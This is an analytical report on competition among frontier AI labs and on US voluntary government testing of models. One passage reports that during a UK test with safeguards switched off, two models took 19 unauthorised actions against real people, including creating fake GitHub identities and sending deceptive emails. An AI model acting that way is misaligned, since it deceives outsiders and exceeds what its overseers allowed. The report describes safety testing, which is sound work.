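*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), the best-known economic case for worrying about concentration, compares AI models with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those platform markets began with fierce competition and heavy losses, then "tipped", as economists put it, leaving one or a few firms earning monopoly profits.

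Korinek and Vipra ask which of the forces that tipped platform markets also apply to AI. Economies of scale and scope are as large as they were for platforms. Network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. User data can improve a model, though it isn't the main source of improvement. Habit keeps some customers from switching. They add a force that platforms lacked, the use of a lab's own models to build better ones. They also worry that cloud and chip companies could favour the labs they have invested in, or cut off those labs' rivals.

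Korinek and Vipra's central argument is about fixed costs. As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer labs, which pushes it towards natural monopoly, where a single firm can serve everyone most cheaply. But the market is also growing, and they thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

They also report evidence against their concern about concentration. Their first draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), circulated when GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models that outranked the original GPT-4. xAI had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding, and prices barely covered running costs, much as in Bertrand's model of price competition.

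Rising fixed costs alone can't explain the concentration. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. If revenue grew faster than compute spending across the whole market, there should have been room for more labs, but business spending on models became much more concentrated over the same period.

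At least one leader's pricing has also moved away from the Bertrand case. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had an operating margin of 15 per cent, excluding stock-based pay and charges for a donation programme. Anthropic could not have paid for its research and still made that margin if its prices had only just covered the cost of running its models. It still faces price competition, though. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, or 5 per cent of its second-quarter revenue.

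The market may be concentrated simply because the leaders have better products. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, not because competition has weakened. Anthropic's gains in coding tools fit that explanation. Korinek and Vipra make a strong argument about scale, but their argument about tipping remains unproven, since the market has not so far tipped to a single firm and the lead has changed hands.

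### Chips, memory and power

Money does not immediately buy compute when chips are scarce. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was scheduling its training runs around peak hours to save money, although the big cloud companies were about to invest nearly $700 billion in a single year. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described chip demand as exceeding supply. Fast memory rose from 52 per cent of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 per cent by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Scarce memory would explain the rise, but so would chips with more memory.

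Anthropic's accounts give the clearest evidence that early contracts matter. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It explained in its share prospectus that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It also had $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for the donation programme.

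Anthropic does not say how much more it pays for short-term compute. If the difference were 25%, the premium would come to $1 billion, and without it the quarter's loss would have been a profit. A newcomer without long contracts would have to pay short-term prices for all its compute, and would not have $17 billion in quarterly revenue to cover them.

The leading labs are now trying to reserve computing capacity for years ahead. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. The company also intends to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), but it will still own little of the infrastructure it uses. The trade newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex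 Next to $321.4 Billion*, notes that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Figures from Cottier and colleagues show that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. But Cottier and colleagues warned in 2024 that securing enough power could delay the largest clusters. A company that reserves power early may therefore keep an advantage long after its present chips are obsolete.

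Chip contracts give a less lasting advantage, and they can become a burden. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips arrive, which leaves a chip worth a fifth of its original price after five years. A lab that leased chips at the height of a shortage could pay more than a rival that waited. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic has to honour its commitments even if demand slows, while its customers can leave at any time. The evidence for the shortage is strong, but a chip contract signed today gives a head start of a few years at most.

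### Investment by cloud and chip companies

Cloud and chip companies have paid for much of the leading labs' growth. By late 2024, Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, according to Korinek and Vipra. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, also describes an option for Amazon to invest up to $5.0 billion more and a credit facility that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute. The lab spends much of the money on chips from the same partner that provided it.

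Investments by chip and cloud suppliers in leading labs could shut out rivals. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI asked its investors, who included Nvidia, not to invest in competing labs. If the main suppliers all agreed to such terms, a newcomer would have trouble finding a backer that could also provide chips. But suppliers have also backed labs other than the leaders. Microsoft and Nvidia both invested in Mistral and Inflection, and Alibaba and Tencent invested in Moonshot. Even with this backing, Inflection lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

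Korinek and Vipra also feared that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and a developer of rival models, could use its position to "strangle" OpenAI. That has not happened, and OpenAI now has several other suppliers.

The leading labs need their suppliers' money less than they used to. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the next limit on the growth of frontier compute. Meanwhile, the suppliers are reaching the limits of what they can fund from their own operations. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026.

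There is good evidence that investment from suppliers gave OpenAI and Anthropic an important head start. It looks less like a lasting advantage now that both companies can fund themselves from revenue and other investors. Smaller developers with little revenue still depend on a supplier's backing.

### Scarce staff

Few people have trained a frontier model, and most of them learned how at a frontier lab. Korinek and Vipra argue that these researchers are worth more when they work together and have plenty of compute, so they prefer employers that already have both. A newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Higher pay can't quickly increase their number, because the skills take years to learn. Universities have also lost many of the people who would teach the next generation. Industry hired 73 per cent of new AI PhD graduates in 2022, up from 21 per cent in 2004.

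Frontier projects need more of these people than they once did. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4. Google listed 941 for Gemini Ultra, though many of them spent only a little of their time on it. Cottier and colleagues assumed typical pay of about $330,000 a year, including equity. They warned against projecting the staff share of costs into the future, and more recent figures are hard to find. Epoch AI, for example, could not separate staff costs from other spending in Anthropic's accounts.

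The leading labs can afford to outbid most rivals for researchers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated annual revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, both higher than at any technology company in the *Forbes* list of the 2,000 largest public companies. A researcher who costs $2 million a year would cost Anthropic a seventh of its revenue per employee, but would cost a start-up with revenue of $1 million per employee twice that revenue.

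But staff are also the hardest asset for a lab to keep, and it can lose the head start they provide if they resign. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's main competitor, and Reflection's founders came from Google DeepMind. People who leave know which experiments failed, which may save a new employer a great deal of compute. Experienced staff are scarce, though the evidence on how scarce is mostly anecdotal or old.

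### User data and existing products

Google and Meta have large stores of data that other labs can't easily copy. Both have trained models on material from their own platforms, including YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and xAI has used posts from X. Public data has become harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 finding that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering programs. Such blocks hurt newcomers most, because older labs collected much of their text before the blocks were in place.

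A lab can also learn from its users. More users produce more examples of what people want, which improve the model and attract still more users. But the economist Joshua Gans showed that this loop does not guarantee dominance. If each additional example improves the model less than the one before, a lagging firm gains more from new data than the leader does and can close part of the gap. Labs that are short of data can also use existing models to generate training examples, in which case they need more compute instead.

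Data does not seem to have been decisive so far. Google probably has more of it than any other lab, yet its share of business API spending fell by more than half in a year. Meta has billions of users, but its Llama models have almost disappeared from OpenRouter. Both companies might have done worse without their data, but if proprietary data were the main source of the lead, they should be in front.

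Existing products help a lab reach customers even if they don't improve its model. Google and Microsoft have added AI to their office software, where hundreds of millions of people can use it without choosing a new supplier. At the end of 2023, Microsoft had an estimated 30 per cent of generative AI sales and ChatGPT had 39 per cent, although Microsoft relied largely on OpenAI's models.

Habit may keep customers with a chatbot more than with an API. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee for one chatbot has little reason to buy a second. A business that pays by the token can send each task to a different model, although rewriting and testing its software takes work. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions, so most of its sales are in the part of the market where switching should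 be easier. Few of its customers seem to have left so far. By September 2026, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to the company's measure of revenue retention. This growth shows that customers like the product, but it is little evidence of whether they could replace it.

Distribution is therefore an advantage with consumers and office workers, and may remain one. But it did not keep OpenAI ahead in revenue, even though ChatGPT has a much larger audience than Anthropic's chatbot.

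### Using unreleased models for research

A lab's competitors may not be able to use its best model. If that model speeds up the lab's own research, the lab will build the next one sooner, and the next model may speed up research even more. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop". They argue that it could keep widening the leader's lead, provided that progress does not become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model could improve itself without human help and leave its developer with a monopoly.

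In 2024, Google's report that AI wrote more than a quarter of its new code was one of the few pieces of evidence that labs were using AI to build better AI. The labs now make much stronger claims. In its November 2026 prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Anthropic has some interest in impressing investors, but it also faces legal liability for misleading them.

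Using AI to speed up research helps a lab pull ahead only if its rivals speed up less. Suppose that lab A's unreleased model makes its research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, while lab B's model makes its research 1.2 times as fast. In a year, A does 1.5 years' worth of research and B does 1.2, so A gains 3.6 months on B. If A releases its model after three months, and B then uses it to work just as fast as A, A gains less than one month. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how long labs keep their best models to themselves.

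Compute also limits the loop. Experiments and other exploratory work used most of the research compute at all three companies that Denain and Wu studied, and even if a model writes code instantly, running that code still takes chips and time. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, eliminating the other half only doubles its speed. A model that chose better experiments, or found ways to run them on fewer chips, would loosen this limit. Either way, a lab with both a strong unreleased model and plenty of chips would benefit most.

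There is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up research at the leading labs, but almost none on whether it helps one of them more than another. So far the speed-up looks like a head start. It could become a lasting advantage if it grows from one model to the next and labs delay releasing their models. During the delay, OpenAI and Anthropic would each still have their own powerful models to use, while a smaller developer would have only what the leaders had already released.

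## Can smaller developers catch up?

Smaller developers have repeatedly matched the leading labs' public models within a few months, at lower prices. If they can keep doing so, each new frontier model will lead for only a few months before customers have a cheaper alternative. Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, because most smaller developers publish their weights.

### How many months behind?

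The usual way to measure the gap is to count the days since a closed model first scored at least as well as the current best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

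The lag of open-weight models at launch has shown no steady trend since 2024. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. These figures understate the usual lag, which grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release.

Epoch AI avoids that problem by averaging over every day in a period. It found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This increase may not mean much, because changing the definition of catching up makes a larger difference. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test scores. When it instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher,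 the 2026 lag rose to six months.

Extrapolating the gap has not worked well either. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, a post for the AI company Doubleword, fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's headline index. The lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and the fitted line reached zero around December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found a gap of 93 days on a related index. Dborin had not taken the forecast seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

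Mozilla used data from the evaluator METR to compare the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, and estimated that open models lagged by 4.4 months. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. If progress sped up until task length doubled every three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. The difference in what the models can do can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

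Open-weight models are further behind in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

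### Do the benchmarks flatter the followers?

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Amazon (2026) published results that fit this suspicion when it released Ergo. It ran many models on a public programming benchmark, DeepSWE, and on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training data. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved at the first attempt.

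| Model | DeepSWE (public) | Amazon's software tasks (private) | Amazon's longest tasks (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, closed | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, closed | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, closed | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.5, closed, previous generation | 69.2 | 55.3 | 7.3 |
| Ergo | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.5 | 44.3 | 9.7 |
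| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Reflection's Beam | 42.0 | 26.4 | 0.8 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every closed model on the public benchmark but is 27 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the private software tasks. The best closed model solves more than three times as many of the longest tasks as the best open-weight model. Amazon chose the private tasks and built Ergo for this kind of work, so the choice of tasks may partly explain Ergo's lead over the other open-weight models. It would not explain why Kimi does so much worse against Opus on these tasks than on the public benchmark.

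Some of the private results favor the followers. Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro both beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released only in April 2026.

### Why followers can move fast

It takes less and less compute to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scores 133 and took about a sixth as many operations (3.3 × 10²⁴). In January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with roughly an eleventh of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5's compute speculative.

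Published research accounts for part of the saving. Most large open-weight models now use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network processes each token. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion at a time, so each token takes about a twentieth of the arithmetic the full network would need. A developer can also skip pretraining by starting from another developer's published weights.

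Prices have fallen with costs. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens at its launch in 2023. A far more capable model, Ergo, costs $1 and $3 for the same amounts (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark.

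Token prices are a poor guide to what a task costs. Kimi K3.1 Pro's token prices are $2 and $10, yet Amazon found that Ergo was only about 10 per cent cheaper per task, at $1.41 against $1.58 for Kimi. Ergo presumably needs more tokens to do the same work.

Falling training costs can help smaller developers match last year's frontier models but may not help them catch up with this year's, because the leading developers can use the same methods with far more chips.

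### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower use some of what a leader spent. To train a student model, the follower sends the teacher model a prompt *x* and records its answer as a series of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum is small when the student would have been likely to write the same answer. If the answers include the teacher's working, the student can pick up methods of reasoning as well as facts.

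The outputs themselves are cheap. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train smaller models that it released alongside R1 in January 2025. Suppose that a follower bought as many answers from Claude Opus 5.5, each 5,000 tokens long. At $20 per million output tokens, they would cost

800,000 × 5,000 × $20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $80,000.

Limits on access, rather than price, stop smaller developers from training their models on the outputs of leading ones. The leading labs' terms forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models, and the labs can close accounts that collect answers in bulk. OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning from users since 2024, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

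Developers can get around some of these barriers by training on the answers of leading models, a method called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The two Republican chairmen conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on this practice. They relied partly on classified briefings, and it is unclear how far behind the Chinese models would be without distillation. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because a model that only imitated another would be unlikely to outperform it, and Kimi K3.1 Pro outperforms American models on some public tests.

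### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a follower catching up. In January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released its first public model trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of the same kind. Commentators compared the leading labs' budgets with a training cost of $5.6 million, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day.

The $5.6 million came from DeepSeek's technical paper on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in the paper that this covered only the official training run, not the earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000.

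At Z.ai and MiniMax, final training runs took 12 to 23 per cent of research compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $45 million. That is several times the headline figure for its final run, but at most about 1 per cent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024.

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of training on data "unlawfully obtained" from American AI companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). If DeepSeek did learn partly from American models, its own costs don't include the cost of building those models.

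R1 took little business from the leaders. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) even claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think the models of mid-2026 are different, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

### Chinese models in American companies

A developer can now improve its own model cheaply, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, Moonshot greatly increased the reinforcement learning on its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, instead of pretraining a new one. Moonshot also cut the price by a third, to half that of Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

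By Moonshot's figures, its model scores 65.7 per cent on a test of command-line programming, close to Opus 5.5's 66.4 per cent, but only 31.5 per cent on a test of rebuilding whole programs, where Opus 5.5 scores 65.0 per cent. Moonshot also gave up some capability to publish the weights. It removed cybersecurity material from the training data, and the model's score on the company's own hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent.

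American companies use such models for routine work at large scale. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model of its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot base model. The public learned this only when an outside developer identified the base model.

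Few of these companies have abandoned the leading labs. The start-up Lindy replaced Anthropic's models with DeepSeek's V4, but most firms mix suppliers, as 中财网's *DoorDash等企业转用中国AI模型 大幅降低使用成本* (2026) reports. DoorDash moved simpler tasks from Anthropic's cheaper model to Kimi K2.6 and uses Anthropic's more expensive Fable 5 for hard ones. According to 杨 (2026), in *因使用中国Kimi写代码，美国最大外卖平台 DoorDash 被调查*, this combination performed better and cost less in the company's tests than two Anthropic models together.

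Switching is easiest between hosts of the same open-weight model. Two days after Amazon released Ergo, nine providers were selling it, the cheapest at 10 per cent below Amazon's price, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Changing to a different model can be harder. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace Chinese models in most of its uses almost immediately, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

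Airbnb and DoorDash have paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose open weights they use. That use may reduce the leading labs' sales, but it gives the developers no money for their next models. The developers have begun to respond with new licences that, the House committees note, require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo

Mistral is the clearest recent case of a small company training a large model. It trained the trillion-parameter Large 4 from scratch in about two months, with a science team of roughly 300 and 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres (Franzen 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*). Even if each chip is equivalent to three H100s, the cluster had less than 1 per cent of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

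Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming, from 28 to 41 per cent before Mistral released the weights on October 29. This put it one point ahead of GLM-5.3. When Amazon ran the same benchmark, Large 4 scored only 30 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 37, so the order depends on how the tester sets up the model. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Large 4's code to Claude Opus 5.5's on only 22 per cent of prompts.

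Large 4 is good evidence that a smaller developer can build a useful model on a modest cluster, but weak evidence that such a developer can reach the frontier. On Amazon's private software tasks, Large 4 scored less than half of what Opus 5.5 did.

Amazon's Ergo did better, but Amazon is a large company. Fried notes that Amazon has an advantage over independent developers because it can give the model away and still earn money by running it on its own chips. Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models. Ergo therefore adds a competitor to the model market but leaves more of the business with Amazon, which already supplies the leading developers.

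### Which challengers are small?

Several of the strongest open-weight models come from companies with enormous resources, including Amazon, Alibaba, Meta and Nvidia. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are much smaller, but they are not self-supporting. Alibaba and Tencent back Moonshot, and a hedge fund's profits paid for DeepSeek's early work. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and survive on state investment and subsidised compute. If so, they may have to raise their prices.

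In the United States, well-funded start-ups have had trouble staying independent. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025, and Google began supplying it with chips the same year. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025, then lost one co-founder to Meta and two more to OpenAI within months. Other start-ups had already lost their leaders through licence-and-hire deals, in which a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff. Reflection still has its founders but rents servers from SpaceX, the parent of a competing lab.

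Mistral is the only developer in Amazon's comparison that clearly combines a small budget, its own computing hardware and a large model trained from scratch, and it is among the weaker developers in that comparison.

### Is a lead of a few months enough?

A short lead can be very profitable. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $23 billion every four months and spends about $13 billion of it on compute and infrastructure. Not all of that revenue depends on having the newest model, but the lab can recover the cost of a training run without years of exclusivity. It may also have a newer model on sale by the time a competitor matches the previous one.

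Business spending fits this pattern. Among American companies, open-weight models now process more tokens but earn a smaller share of revenue. The companies seem to be giving easy work to cheap models and paying the leaders for hard work, and the results on Amazon's longest tasks suggest why.

The leaders could also hold back their best models so that followers cannot distil them and customers cannot compare them. One case suggests that this may delay followers less than expected. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Five months later, according to the House committees, an American frontier developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level.

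### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be the lag on private tests over several generations of models, counted from when a lab finishes a model rather than when it releases it. If the lag stayed near four to six months, that would mean any one advantage is temporary. If it grew, especially on long tasks, that would mean the advantages are accumulating.

To show that followers restrain the leaders, one would have to see how a closed model's price and sales change once an open-weight model matches it. Even a constant lag would not prove restraint. Anthropic's recent price cuts suggest it, but they may have been a response to OpenAI rather than to Moonshot.

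Restrictions on distillation offer another test. If followers fell further behind after labs closed off bulk access to their models, that would show that the followers' speed had depended on the leaders. The longer lag in cybersecurity, where labs are most cautious about access, suggests such dependence, but Moonshot's decision to remove cybersecurity material from its training data would also lengthen the lag.

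An independent developer's finances matter as much as its benchmark scores in judging whether it can catch up. If a smaller developer funded several successive models from its own sales while staying within a few months of the frontier, that would be strong evidence that the leaders can be challenged. Without such a company, the leaders' closest followers will be those backed by a rich parent company, a patient investor or a government.

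## How does voluntary government review work, and who takes part?

In the United States, voluntary review grew out of promises that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023. It now includes government tests of unreleased models and, since June 2026, a procedure for giving security agencies early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The group of participants has since narrowed. Some smaller developers signed the 2023 promises, but the five companies known to have testing agreements are all frontier labs or technology giants.

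### From promises to tests

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised to test products internally and externally before release, guard against cyberattacks and insider threats, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. The White House (2023) presented the commitments as steps companies could take while it worked on regulation.

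These promises were fairly easy to make. The external testers did not have to work for the government, and a company could sign without training a frontier model. The signatories included smaller developers, such as Cohere and Inflection, and companies that mainly sold software with AI features, such as Adobe and Salesforce.

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models for testing before and after release (Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*). The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots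 toward safety*, 2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted the five companies with announced agreements as all the major frontier labs. Epoch AI's list has Meta in place of Microsoft, but Meta had no announced agreement.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI can test a model before its public release and again afterwards. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards, or none, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, evaluators learn little about how much help it could give a user who got past the refusal. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

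By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. NIST does not break the total down by developer, so the figure does not show how closely CAISI has examined any one lab.

The agreements give CAISI access to a model but no veto over its release. NIST describes the results as a way to share information and encourage voluntary improvements. If CAISI finds a serious fault, the lab can fix it, delay the launch or release the model anyway.

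### The British testers and the American wish to go first

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release, with developers' consent. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a memo from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues judge the British government's role in testing more institutionalised than the one planned in the American framework. Microsoft has signed an agreement with the institute similar to its American one, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

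The institute has also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off important cybersecurity safeguards. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring because the test exposed outsiders to the dangerous behaviour it was meant to find.

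Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that some American officials wanted early access too, under a system that would let the government see new models first but not block them. The June order comes close to this by providing for government access before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners". It does not mention foreign testers.

In August it was still unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If the UK qualified, a lab that followed the order's sequence would let the American agencies test a model before the British institute; otherwise, the lab could give both governments access at the same time under the order.

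### The June order, step by step

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2. The administration had earlier considered a mandatory 90-day review, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026), but settled on a voluntary window of up to 30 days. The published order sets out four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
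2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply during this time.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will have early access.

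Under the order, the 30 days come before a covered model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. If a lab planned to give its partners a model on March 31, the agencies could have it from March 1. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public launch could come days or months after March 31.

The partner stage is meant to give defenders a head start through early access. A model that can find unknown software flaws can help a bank repair its systems, but it can also help a criminal break into them. Elsewhere, the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might receive covered frontier models.

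The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave dangerous help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify under the order's text. The benchmark is also classified, so a developer may not be able to tell in advance whether its model will qualify.

Ropes & Gray, another law firm, points out that this puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian standards body, in charge of the decision. The criteria will not go through the public comment process that usually accompanies federal standards. A developer outside the United States might hesitate to hand its model to an American intelligence agency. The order gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consultative role and does not explain how CAISI's existing tests fit into the new process.

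The order also does not say what should happen if the agencies find a serious danger. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

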